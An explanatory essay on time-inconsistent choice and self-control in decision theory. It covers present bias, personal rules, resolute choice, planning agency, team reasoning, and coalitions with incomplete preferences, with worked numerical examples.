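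In Lattimore and Hutter's example of this failure, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 2/3 at the second step and grows towards 1 the longer it waits. The agent counts only the current step and the next, so at each step it plans to stop at the next one, where the reward is larger. When it gets there it makes the same plan again, and it never collects anything. An exponential discounter would wait a while and then take the reward.

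### Present bias

Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) reports that research on animals and people had led psychologists to conclude that discounting is roughly *hyperbolic* rather than exponential. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away gets a weight of (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), where α and γ are positive constants. Setting both to 1 gives 1/(1 + t), the rule of Miller and Yampolskiy's impatient agent. Hyperbolic discounters are very impatient about short delays and much less so about long ones.

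Hyperbolas are awkward to work with, so Laibson used a simpler formula with the same general shape. He took it from Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, where the players are generations and each generation cares about its descendants, though less than about itself. Laibson applied the formula to the successive selves of one person and called it *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting:

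U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period from now, and so on. The factor δ discounts each further period exponentially, while β, the *present bias*, reduces all future utility by the same proportion. If β = 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. In the version about generations, Phelps and Pollak called this case perfect altruism, and *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) traces it to Ramsey's 1928 work on saving.

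| Periods away | Exponential, δ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A person with the discounting in the last column has a present bias of 0.5 and no other discounting. A task costs her 6 when she does it and pays 10 a period later. When she plans it in advance, she halves both numbers, so the task is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2 and she wants it done. When the time comes to do it, she halves only the payment, because the cost is now immediate. The task is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she skips it.

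Her earlier self would pay up to 2 for a device that made her do the task. An immediate fine of slightly more than 1 would be enough to change her mind, while a fine due a period later would have to exceed 2, because she discounts it by half. But at the moment of acting she would also pay up to 1 to get out of the arrangement, so it has to withstand her attempts to undo it.

Laibson models a person like this as a game with one player for each period. He looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each self's strategy is the best response to the later selves' strategies at every point the game could reach. When there is a last period, the theorist works backwards from it, as the potential addict did when she decided to abstain.

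Predicting one's later selves doesn't always lead to a better outcome. Suppose the same person owns a bottle of wine that would be worth 4 to drink today, 7 tomorrow and 13 the day after. Tomorrow she would drink it, because 7 is more than 0.5 × 13 = 6.5. If she is naive, she expects to hold out for the 13, so today she compares 4 with 6.5 and waits. She then drinks the wine tomorrow and gets 7. If she is sophisticated, she knows she'll give in tomorrow, so she compares 4 with 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, drinks it today and gets 4.

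The sophisticated choice is correct by today's preferences, but yesterday's self would have preferred the naive result by 3.5 to 2. *Who Are I* mentions a similar finding by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, and notes that there is no agreed standard for ranking naive, precommitted and sophisticated behaviour.

Selves can also manipulate each other without any formal device. Diamond and Koszegi (2003), in *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting and retirement*, add a retirement decision to Laibson's model. The earlier selves think the self who decides will tend to retire too soon, so they may save less to keep her working. Someone who saw only the person's low savings would probably attribute them to impatience.

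In Laibson's model, the commitment device is an asset that takes one period to sell. By the time the money arrives, the self who ordered the sale is no longer in control, so no self can sell it to pay for an immediate pleasure. The model predicts that people's spending will follow their income closely. It also suggests that easier access to credit may have lowered saving in the United States, and may have made people worse off by removing this protection.

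Laibson notes that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 was illiquid. This is weak evidence that people want to constrain their future selves, because most people who buy a house want somewhere to live. Laibson acknowledges that there are other reasons to hold illiquid assets.

Strotz supposed that most of us are born with present bias, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan as if we discounted exponentially. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, defend time inconsistency. They argue that a forward-looking person should care about her overall well-being in every future period, which includes how she will then regard later periods, and that anyone who does so must be time-inconsistent.

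For example, suppose she counts half of her overall well-being one period from now, a quarter of it two periods from now, an eighth three periods from now, and so on. A pleasure one period away gets a weight of 1/2. A pleasure two periods away counts through next period's well-being (1/2 × 1/2) and also directly (1/4), which again adds up to 1/2. Pleasures at all later dates get the same weight, which is exactly the present bias of 0.5 in the task example. So a person can have present bias without any special weakness for immediate pleasure. To discount exponentially, she would have to count only next period's well-being, with everything later affecting her through it.

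### Schelling's rival selves

The economist Thomas Schelling, who had earlier analysed bargaining between hostile states, described the players differently. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), he treats a smoker as in effect two people, one who wants healthy lungs and a long life and another who loves tobacco. Both selves keep coming back, and each knows the other will return, whereas each of Strotz's selves appears only once.

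The self who wants clean lungs may be in charge most of the time, but the self who wants to smoke needs only an occasional turn to ruin the plan. The first self therefore uses her turns to restrict the second. Schelling mentions smokers who carry no cigarettes, so they have to beg for each one, and dieters who have had their jaws wired shut.

In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling defines the cases he has in mind by the wish to commit. A person's preferences when she acts differ from those she had when she thought about the act beforehand. If she could have made the decision final at that earlier time, she would have chosen differently from how she knew she would choose later. The potential addict and the person with the unpleasant task both fit this definition. Because the definition doesn't specify a cause, his list can also include panic and stage fright.

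Discounting seems a poor explanation for some changes in preference. Panic, for example, changes how a person sees her whole situation, not just how much weight she gives the next hour. A game between successive selves can still describe her, but Strotz's theorem has little bearing on her case because her problem doesn't come from the shape of a discount function.

### Personal rules

Sometimes people resist temptation without any commitment device. They have a rule, such as never drinking alone, and they keep it because they don't want to be someone who breaks it. To explain this, the psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Recursive Self-Prediction*, compares a series of similar choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Each successive self would like to skip her own task and have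 the others do theirs. But if she sees today's choice as a test case for how she'll choose in future, she has more at stake than a single task. Ainslie thinks people experience this extra motivation as willpower.

The task example shows how much is at stake. Suppose that after each task another one just like it follows in the next period with probability p, and that a single lapse ends the rule for good. Doing today's task costs her 1 on balance. It also preserves the rule for later tasks, each of which is worth 2 from where she stands now. The next task arrives with probability p, the one after that with probability p², and so on, so together they are worth

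2p + 2p² + 2p³ + … = 2p/(1 − p).

Keeping the rule is worthwhile when this exceeds 1, which happens when p is above 1/3. At p = 1/2 the later tasks are worth 2, so she does today's task and gains 1 overall. At p = 1/4 they are worth only 2/3, so she skips it. A stronger bias raises the threshold. With β = 0.3, today's task has a net value of −3 to her and each later one is worth 1.2, so p must be above about 0.71.

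If she knows which task will be the last, the rule fails, however long the series. At the last task she has no future left to protect, so she compares −1 with 0 and skips it. At the task before, she knows she'll skip the last one whatever she does now, so she skips that one too. The same reasoning carries back to the first task. The rule also fails if she knows only an upper limit. If she is certain there will never be more than fifty tasks, she would skip the fiftieth, and the same reasoning then applies to every task before it.

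Laibson uses similar reasoning to exclude contracts that would force a later self to save. A self near the end of life would renegotiate the contract, so the self before her would too, and so on.

When there is no known end and p is high enough, the game has too many solutions. The strict rule is an equilibrium, but so is having no rule. If she expects to skip every later task whatever she does today, doing today's task only leaves her worse off by 1, so she skips it, and her expectation comes true. Many other rules lie between these two. The table gives the value of each rule, with p = 0.6, to a self just before she reaches the first task.

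| Rule | Keeping it pays when | Value at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Do every task; a lapse ends the rule | p > 1/3 | 5 |
| Do every task; after a lapse, skip one task and resume | p > 1/2 | 5 |
| Do every second task; a lapse ends the rule | p > 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Do none | always | 0 |

All four are equilibria for the same person with the same preferences. To predict what she'll do, we need to know what she expects herself to do, as well as her discount function and the stakes. Two people with identical tastes could therefore settle into opposite habits.

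Ainslie accepts this consequence. His *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that quasi-hyperbolic functions have trouble predicting how someone can resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, and that true hyperbolas predict this in detail but don't yield unique predictions from a person's prior incentives. The task example seems to count against part of this, because a quasi-hyperbolic discounter can keep a rule while paying full attention to the temptation once she believes that a lapse will end the rule.

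A true hyperbola gives the same kind of result. With the weights 1/(1 + t) from the earlier table, today's task is again worth −1, and the next three are worth about 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5. If the tasks are certain to come and she must do all or none of them, she would accept a rule covering four tasks but not one covering three. The multiplicity comes from repetition, and switching to a simpler discount function doesn't remove it.

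A more awkward problem is explaining why a lapse should end the rule at all. After a lapse she faces the same prospects as before, so if the rule was worth keeping then, it is worth restarting now. But if she foresees that she'll restart it, she loses nothing by lapsing. At p = 1/2, keeping the rule today is worth −1 + 2 = 1, whereas skipping today and resuming tomorrow is worth 2, so she skips. Tomorrow she reasons in the same way. Strotz gave the familiar example of the drinker who says that "the next one is the last one".

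Ainslie's idea of a test case partly answers this. Someone who has just lapsed has some evidence that she is the kind of person who lapses, and so has less reason to believe in a fresh start. The effect depends on how she interprets the lapse. If she decides that birthdays don't count, she can skip the task on a birthday and keep her confidence in the rule. But the rule will protect her only as long as she doesn't find many such exceptions.

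### Whose preferences count?

If a person is a series of players, it isn't obvious what would be good for her. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the best judges of their own interests, has no meaning for choices over time, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared such a person to a family of brothers who share an estate. The oldest living brother divides up each year's income, and every year the oldest dies. The current head of the family may set up an irrevocable trust, or give extra to his favourites now because he knows his successor will neglect them. His wishes are not necessarily the same as the family's interests.

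Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves if the commitment started a couple of years later. He trusted a person to decide between two future dates as well as anyone could, as long as neither date was close. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives this a clear rationale, since β reduces the weight on both dates equally and drops out of the comparison.

Many behavioural economists now go further and judge a person's welfare by the preferences of the first self, who makes the plan before any temptation arrives. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) collects the objections to this. Gul and Pesendorfer thought it odd for a planner to keep protecting the interests of former selves who no longer exist. Others found no principled reason to favour the first self. The objection is stronger for Schelling's rival selves, because the self who makes the plans isn't always the one to side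 with, as when a diet turns into anorexia.

Caliendo and Findley ask whether the later selves would object. They compare the plan that the first self would impose if she could with the equilibrium that results when sophisticated selves can't commit. If every self strictly prefers the plan to the equilibrium, holding the later selves to it makes none of them worse off.

In one of their examples, a tree bears one fruit per period. A self can eat it unripe or leave it for one period to ripen. Suppose that unripe fruit is worth 1, ripe fruit is worth 2, and β = 0.4 with no other discounting. The first self makes no choices and wants every fruit left to ripen. But in equilibrium, every self who faces a new fruit eats it unripe, because 1 now is worth more to her than 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 later.

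Only the self who faces the first fruit might object to the plan, because she has to wait with no ripe fruit from earlier to eat. If the tree lasts two periods and bears one fruit, the plan gives her 0.8 and the equilibrium gives her 1, so she objects. If it lasts three periods and bears two fruits, the plan gives her 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6. The equilibrium gives her 1 for her own fruit plus 0.4 for the next one, or 1.4, so she prefers the plan, as do all the others.

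Adding periods strengthens the agreement. The first eater gives up the same amount however long the tree lives, but each extra period brings another fruit that she would like someone to leave until it is ripe. Caliendo and Findley prove more generally that all selves favour the plan if and only if the number of decision points exceeds a threshold, and that two are never enough. With β = 0.1, the tree must live for 11 periods for all selves to agree. If ripe fruit is only a third better than unripe, it must live for 6 periods at β = 0.4 and 29 at β = 0.1. They also calculate thresholds for dividing up a cake that doesn't spoil, and find that between 4 and 9 decision points are enough under a wide range of assumptions.

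The original task example is similar. With a single task, the self who has to do it loses 1 and objects to any device. With two tasks in a row, she loses 1 on her own and gains 2 from the next, so she would accept a device that enforced both. The self who faces the second task also prefers this to doing neither, since she receives the 10 from the first task just as she gives up the 6 for her own. She would prefer even more to skip her own task, so a personal rule fails here and only a device works.

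The result depends on selves who care about one another. If each cared only about her own moment, any move away from the equilibrium would hurt at least one of them, however many there were. The result also compares the first self's plan only with the equilibrium without commitment. Other plans may beat that equilibrium for everyone too, and Caliendo and Findley acknowledge that they can't say in general which one the selves would choose if they could all negotiate together. So even if every self would accept the first self's plan as an improvement, her wishes may have no special authority.

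The result also does not help the potential addict. Her selves disagree about what is worth having, and after she has tried the drug only one decision remains, so no later self could reward her for stopping by showing restraint in turn.

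## The view that a rational agent can simply keep its plan

If an agent's successive selves are treated as players in a game, a plan is only a forecast of what the later selves will do. A sophisticated chooser plans to do what she expects her later self to want anyway, and the plan gives that self no extra reason to do it. Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, objects that this account leaves no room for willpower.

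One of her examples comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin. A filmgoer has four Saturdays in which to write a report, and she must miss one film to write it. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her in turn, so her best plan is to miss the first. But each Saturday's self counts that evening's film double. If she is naive, she compares 6 with 5 on the first Saturday, 10 with 8 on the second and 16 with 13 on the third. She goes out each time and misses the best film. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go out on the third Saturday, so she writes the report on the second. Knowing that, she goes out on the first. Either way, she can't carry out the best plan without a commitment device.

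Several philosophers think that a rational agent could just write the report on the first Saturday because that was the plan. They disagree about what would make this rational.

### Resolute choice and separability

McClennen's resolute chooser settles on the plan she judges best at the start and lets that judgment govern her later choices. To defend this, McClennen rejects *separability*, the assumption that an agent at any point in a decision tree must choose as if the tree began there. Under separability, past events and past plans matter only if they affect the outcomes still available.

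Rejecting separability lets an agent with the Allais preferences keep her plan. Once she learns that her ticket is not one of 35–100, she chooses between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Separability requires her to make the same choice whatever tickets 35–100 would have paid. A resolute agent takes the sure money if they would have paid $2,400 and gambles if they would have paid nothing, even though her remaining options are the same in both cases.

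McClennen's *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990) describes the conflict in general terms. If an agent's way of evaluating options breaks either of two conditions, one of them a form of independence, then there is a decision tree in which separability and two further assumptions make the agent abandon its plan. McClennen attributes this problem to separability, whereas most theorists attribute it to the agent's preferences.

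He also argues on practical grounds that, however events turn out, a resolute agent does better than a sophisticated one who pays a fee to be held to the same plan. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen sets out the obvious reply that nobody can choose this way. People can make resolutions, but when the time comes they will choose afresh, so those who set out to be resolute will end up like naive choosers. A potential addict would then become addicted, so she should rely on her resolve only if she would rely on a commitment device that was equally likely to fail.

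McClennen says in *Connections* (1990) that he was defending resolute choice specifically for an agent whose evaluations don't fit expected utility. The view is easier to accept for such an agent than for the potential addict, because the agent with Allais preferences wants the same prizes throughout and can keep judging the gamble as a whole, while the addict has to act against what she now wants.

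### Choosing a way of deliberating

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier also offer a more general defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) summarises. They hold that a rational agent follows the procedure for deliberating that best serves her concerns, and that this procedure doesn't always pick the act that best serves them.

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle separates the two. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He pays in the morning, before you are due to drink it, and he forbids side bets and hypnosis.

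Suppose the money is worth 100 and the illness is worth −1. An agent that always picks the best act won't drink, because by the afternoon it has nothing to gain from drinking. It knows this at midnight, so it can't form the intention, and it gets 0. An agent that sticks to any plan it did well to adopt can form the intention, and it gets 99. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that drinking the toxin is rational, and even required.

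The argument's doubtful step is to infer that drinking is rational because being someone who drinks is beneficial. Derek Parfit described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats can't influence him. Taking the drug is sensible, but his ravings afterwards are still irrational. Gauthier could reply that the drugged man isn't deliberating at all, whereas the toxin drinker is following a procedure she can endorse. But even if she endorses it as a policy, in the afternoon she still has to drink something that will make her ill for no further benefit, and many philosophers find it incredible that drinking it could be rationally required.

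### Intentions and resolutions

Michael Bratman's defence of planning avoids that conclusion. He starts from people's limited time to think. An intention settles a question in advance, so the agent can stop weighing the alternatives and start working out the means. Unlike desires, intentions have to be consistent with one another. Someone can want to spend August in Rome and also want to spend it in Oslo, but she can't rationally intend both.

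Bratman holds that agents are under rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. The philosopher John Broome's version of the Abraham story shows why this might help. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they are not equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may also reasonably turn back when he reaches it. But if he does both, he ends up worse off than if he had never left, because he has damaged his son's trust for nothing. He would have avoided this by sticking to either plan.

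Bratman also asks whether the agent would regret, at the plan's end, having revised it. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up, and he ends in agony that no sum could make worthwhile. If he had planned to stop at a low setting, he would regret having revised the plan. Bratman takes this foreseeable regret as a reason not to revise the plan. Someone who collects the toxin money and then pours the toxin away has nothing to regret, so this argument gives her no reason to drink it.

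Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that even gradual temptations require a plan. Someone browsing the web instead of writing a memo has to stop in time to finish the memo, but one more second of browsing never makes the difference. She only has to stop early enough, and it doesn't matter whether she chose the moment beforehand.

In later work, Bratman suggested that there may be rational pressure on an agent to change her current preferences, rather than saying, as he had before, that she rationally acts against them. His *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) bases the norms of planning on self-governance, both at a time and over time, and arrives at what he calls a modest plan conservatism. This view gives past plans some weight, but it would be hard to derive an obligation to drink the toxin from it.

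The philosopher Richard Holton studies *resolutions*, intentions a person forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. For him, willpower consists in not reconsidering these resolutions. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, similarly treat resolve as a distinct rational capacity. This lets them explain how someone can be weak-willed without acting against her better judgement, as when a dieter persuades herself that today is an exception and then eats the cake.

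*Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief* notes that acting on an earlier intention reduces the influence of vivid or emotionally charged facts, but that the agent may also have better evidence about her circumstances when it is time to act. If she refuses to reconsider, she ignores that evidence. But she can't always tell whether better evidence or a vivid fact is making her want to change course.

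Gold raises a more specific puzzle about resolutions. A busy person who planned her route yesterday can save time by trusting the plan, since she would probably reach the same decision again. But she makes a resolution expecting to disagree with it later. Remembering that she resolved to study tonight is evidence that she now prefers to do something else. A self who reasons only from her present preferences should therefore drop the resolution as soon as she remembers it.

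### The person as a team

Gold's solution begins with *team reasoning*, a theory about groups that Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separately. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low" without seeing the other's choice. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Everyone can see that they should choose high, but in ordinary game theory each player's best choice is whatever she expects the other to choose, so both choosing low is an equilibrium too. Making the players care about each other doesn't help, because their interests already coincide. In team reasoning, a player instead asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of choices, and does her part in it.

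Gold applies this to one person at different times, using an example she devised with Sugden. Jo can study or rest in each of two periods before an exam. She gets −3 in any period when she studies. In the third period she gets 10 if she studied twice, 5 if she studied once, and 0 if she never studied. Each self adds up the experiences of all three selves but counts her own double. The table also gives the unweighted totals, for this exam and for a pass–fail version in which she gets the 10 only if she studied twice.

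| When Jo studies | Value to first self | Value to second self | Total | Total, pass–fail exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| First only | −1 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Second only | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each self merely predicts what the other will do. The second self does better by resting whatever the first does, getting 2 rather than 1 if the first studied and 0 rather than −1 if the first rested. The first self foresees this, so it expects −1 from studying and 0 from resting. Both therefore rest, although each would have preferred that both study.

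A self who reasons as part of a team asks what Jo, the person over time, should do. The best plan is to study in both periods, so she studies. But in the first version of the exam, she should study even if she expects the other self to rest, because a total of 2 is still better than 0. Gold thinks this is unrealistic, since people don't usually start a diet or a course of study unless they expect to continue. She therefore turns to the pass–fail exam, where studying once is worse than not studying at all. If the first self thinks there is a probability p that the second will also reason as part of the team, she should study when

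4p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

or when p is above 3/7. An intention can raise p. When the second self remembers the plan, the memory may remind her that she is part of a longer life, and she may then look at the choice from that point of view. On Gold's account this is how resolutions work. Even if the second self reopens the question, she can still reach the same answer.

In the pass–fail exam, the conflict disappears if each self still gives her own experience double weight, a difficulty that Gold doesn't discuss. After the first self has studied, the second gets −3 − 6 + 10 = 1 by studying and −3 by resting, so she studies without needing willpower, and the first self can predict this. The second self is tempted to rest only if she counts her own experience more than 3⅓ times as much as anyone else's. Gold's calculation assumes that a self who isn't reasoning as part of the team will rest, which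 requires her to be much more selfish than in the original example.

It is also unclear how much the question "What should *we* do?" adds here. Suppose the first self just adopts the total as her own goal, and thinks there is a probability p that the second will do the same. She makes the identical calculation and gets the same 3/7. In Hi-Lo the players choose without seeing each other's moves, whereas Jo's second self knows what the first one did. Once both selves want the highest total, reasoning backwards is enough. (Gold does point out that some theorists doubt whether such reasoning always secures coordination, even between selves with the same aims.)

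### When each contribution is negligible

The wider question matters more in the cases Andreou describes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. She starts from the objection that commitment is redundant if the agent prefers the option they committed to, and irrational if they don't. She replies that some benefits are available only to people who can refrain from choosing what they prefer at the time.

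Saving for retirement can work like Ainslie's series of tasks, in which each self wants to leave the effort to the others. Here, though, one small deposit hardly affects the pension. If the later selves save, today's self can spend the money and still retire comfortably, and if they don't, her deposit is wasted.

Andreou argues that this can happen even if a person is perfectly impartial between her selves. Take a smoker who counts every moment of her life equally. The next cigarette gives her some pleasure and does no harm she will ever notice, so smoking it appears to increase the total good in her life. The same seems true of every cigarette, so adopting that total as her goal won't help her. It might help to ask what she should do as a person who exists over time, because the best plan involves refusing most of the cigarettes, and refusing this one is her present self's part in that plan.

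A commitment device could also solve the problem, if she had one. But Andreou points out that suitable devices can be hard to find, and that people who procrastinate may put off looking for one. So someone who doesn't bind herself may still care about her goal. And if rational agents can be resolute, they don't need to pay to remove the alternatives, because they can get the same result by deciding to keep to their plan.

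### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen makes a related claim about acting for the sake of other people or principles. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* traces how the claim developed. Sen distinguishes commitment from *sympathy*, in which another person's welfare affects one's own. Someone who visits a lonely neighbour to avoid feeling miserable all evening acts from sympathy, and a utility function that includes the neighbour's happiness describes that person well. A committed person chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another available option. An act that happens to be best for her still counts as commitment if she would have done it in some circumstances where it was not.

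If "utility" means the agent's own welfare, committed action doesn't maximise it. But economists more often use the word for a ranking of options that takes everything into account, including the agent's principles. The committed act can then come top of her ranking, and a utility function can represent that ranking. Sen's argument therefore counts against inferring people's welfare from their choices, and is a weaker objection to the mathematics.

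The same work treats commitments as constraints on what an agent ought to want, whereas Sen treats them as motives that compete with her desires. A person's commitment to her own future, for instance, limits how heavily she may discount it. The work therefore rejects the economists Becker and Murphy's conclusion that addiction can be rational.

### Why should the later self comply?

According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thought the later self has an incentive to comply when resolute choice gives the best result for the selves together. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* adds that the plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she acts on it. Planning saves resources that both selves value, such as those a commitment device would use up.

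Jo's original exam seems to meet this condition, since both selves get 1 by studying twice and 0 by resting twice. But once the first self has studied, the second gets 1 by studying and 2 by resting. Although she benefits from being the sort of person who keeps plans, keeping this one leaves her worse off than resting would. The filmgoer's first self has an even weaker reason. Writing the report on the first Saturday is better for her than missing the best film, but worse than being merely sophisticated, because then the second self would write it for her.

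The potential addict fails the test. If we again assume a common scale, her later self ranks stopping last of the three outcomes, so she would rather have abstained than carry out the resolute plan. The plan is best only by the utilities she had before trying the drug, so McClennen's argument gives her later self no reason to follow it.

Bratman's appeal to regret works for Ulysses, who will be glad to have sailed past the Sirens once he can no longer hear them, but not for someone whose tastes have changed for good, because an addict who goes on preferring addiction has nothing to regret. Gold holds that a self must identify with either the moment or the whole person before it can reason about means and ends. She accepts that a self who gives in to temptation may be reasoning correctly from the point of view of the moment, and that whatever is wrong with giving in must lie outside that reasoning.

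The question is then one for psychology. Gold cites experiments in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient, and others in which people became more patient when researchers strengthened that feeling. These results are encouraging for her theory, but they concern generosity towards future selves, whereas keeping a resolution also requires some loyalty to a past self.

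### A taste for keeping plans

A defender of the standard theory can reply that resolute people simply like to keep their plans. Once the potential addict has tried the drug, stopping is worth 3 to her and addiction 8. If keeping her plan is worth an extra k, she stops when k is more than 5, as McClennen's resolute chooser would. She is also sophisticated, because she predicts correctly that she will stop. The toxin puzzle disappears too if breaking a promise to oneself would bother someone more than a day's illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions people who would drink the toxin because they were afraid of being jinxed if they took the money and didn't.

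In one sense this is still the standard theory, with a utility function over histories that include the agent's plans. Like any such function, it explains nothing if we can set k to whatever fits the agent's behaviour, but we can test it if k is fixed. With k = 6, she should stop when addiction is worth 8 to her and give in when it is worth more than 9. If k is a reward for keeping plans, she should make pointless plans to collect it. If k is a penalty for breaking them, she should be reluctant to plan when her circumstances might change. Few people seem to make plans just for the pleasure of completing them, so a penalty is more plausible.

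The alternative is to treat a plan as a filter that removes options before the agent compares the rest. Roy models Bratman's theory this way in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*. An agent that intends to get one of certain prizes discards every lottery that gives it too small a chance of doing so, and ranks the rest as before. Suppose a traveller intends to visit either Cardiff or Bangkok and discards any lottery with less than a 90% chance of reaching one of them. She never considers the lottery a theorist would use to measure her utility for Bangkok, which gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Roy concludes that continuity fails and that the usual proof of an expected-utility representation no longer works.

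With a strict filter, the strength of the temptation makes no difference, because the agent doesn't compare the tempting option with anything. Bratman's agents, however, may reconsider when something is wrong with the plan. If a strong enough temptation counts as something wrong, the filter will be hard to distinguish from a fixed k by looking at choices alone.

The two models still differ in how much thinking they require. Roy considered keeping all the discarded options together at the bottom of the agent's ranking. He rejected the idea because the agent would then be working with the full set of options again, and a plan is meant to reduce that set.

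## The view that a coalition is a different kind of agent

Plans and personal rules help selves who take turns, but the diner's two interests, dessert and weight loss, have to settle on one order together. Even if each interest is an expected-utility maximiser, the coalition they form need not be one. If every member has a veto, the coalition's preferences are incomplete. If the members insist that each get a fair chance, the coalition's preferences violate the independence axiom instead.

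### Members with vetoes

Doubts about completeness long predate talk of subagents. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage that *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) quotes. He thought that it, like other axioms, misdescribes real people, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for rational people. His paper began the search for an expected-utility theorem without completeness.

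Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a precise version. They keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. An agent that meets these conditions has a set of utility functions, essentially unique, and it finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every utility function in the set.

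This is how a committee behaves when each of its members has a veto. Suppose the diner's two interests are pleasure and health. Cake is worth 10 to pleasure and 0 to health, salad is worth 0 and 10, and fruit is worth 4 to each. Neither cake nor salad can replace fruit, because one member would veto the change. But a coin toss between cake and salad is worth 5 to each, so both members prefer the toss to fruit. The committee can't rank the toss against cake, because switching from cake to the toss would lose 5 for pleasure and gain 5 for health. Such a coalition obeys independence, so it never strictly prefers a toss to both of its possible outcomes.

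In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth reaches a similar view by a different argument. He describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. The agent won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, even with a tiny bonus that would persuade an indifferent agent to swap. It refuses because it behaves like a committee in which one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

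Wentworth shows that for any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles, there is a committee of utility maximisers whose unanimous decisions match the agent's. The smallest such committee has as many members as the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is the fewest scales needed so that B is preferred to A exactly when B is higher on all of them. The pizza agent's preferences need two scales, so its smallest committee has two members.

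Wentworth cares about such agents mainly because their choices can depend on their history. His favourite example is a financial market. The traders' wealth changes with every trade, so two markets with the same prices today may respond differently to the same offer tomorrow. The market can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another, because the traders who would lose from the change would never agree to it. He suspects people are similar, with several inner parties negotiating over what to do.

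He left uncertainty as an open problem. Dubra and colleagues had already solved it for lotteries with known probabilities, although their committee may need infinitely many members. Their theorem doesn't cover members who disagree about the probabilities. It also shows only that the agent chooses as if it had a committee inside it, which matters when someone suggests that the members could make a deal.

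### Contracting the vetoes away

Vetoes can be expensive. Suppose a coalition of two members will receive one of two offers tomorrow, each equally likely. One offer gives +5 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other gives −1 to the first and +5 to the second. If they keep their vetoes, whoever stands to lose will block the offer, and both get 0. If they sign a binding contract today to accept whatever comes, each of them expects

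½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2.

Both want to sign. Tomorrow, however, one of them will face a loss of 1 and want her veto back, because she will then be choosing between −1 and 0. She won't have learned anything that makes the contract a mistake, since she already knew she had an even chance of losing.

If similar offers keep coming, she has the same reason to accept the loss that someone has to keep one of Ainslie's personal rules. If she withdrew now, the contract would end and she would lose the later offers, each worth 2 to her on average. If there is only one offer, something else has to keep her from withdrawing.

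Contracts like this changed Wentworth's mind about vetoes. He had argued that nothing was wrong with an agent whose preferences had gaps, but he withdrew that claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which describes two people, David and John, who must agree on a pizza.

| Topping | Utility to David | Utility to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
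| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and the only offer is anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and the only offer is pepperoni, David refuses. They could do better if John accepted the first swap in return for David accepting the second. Together they would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

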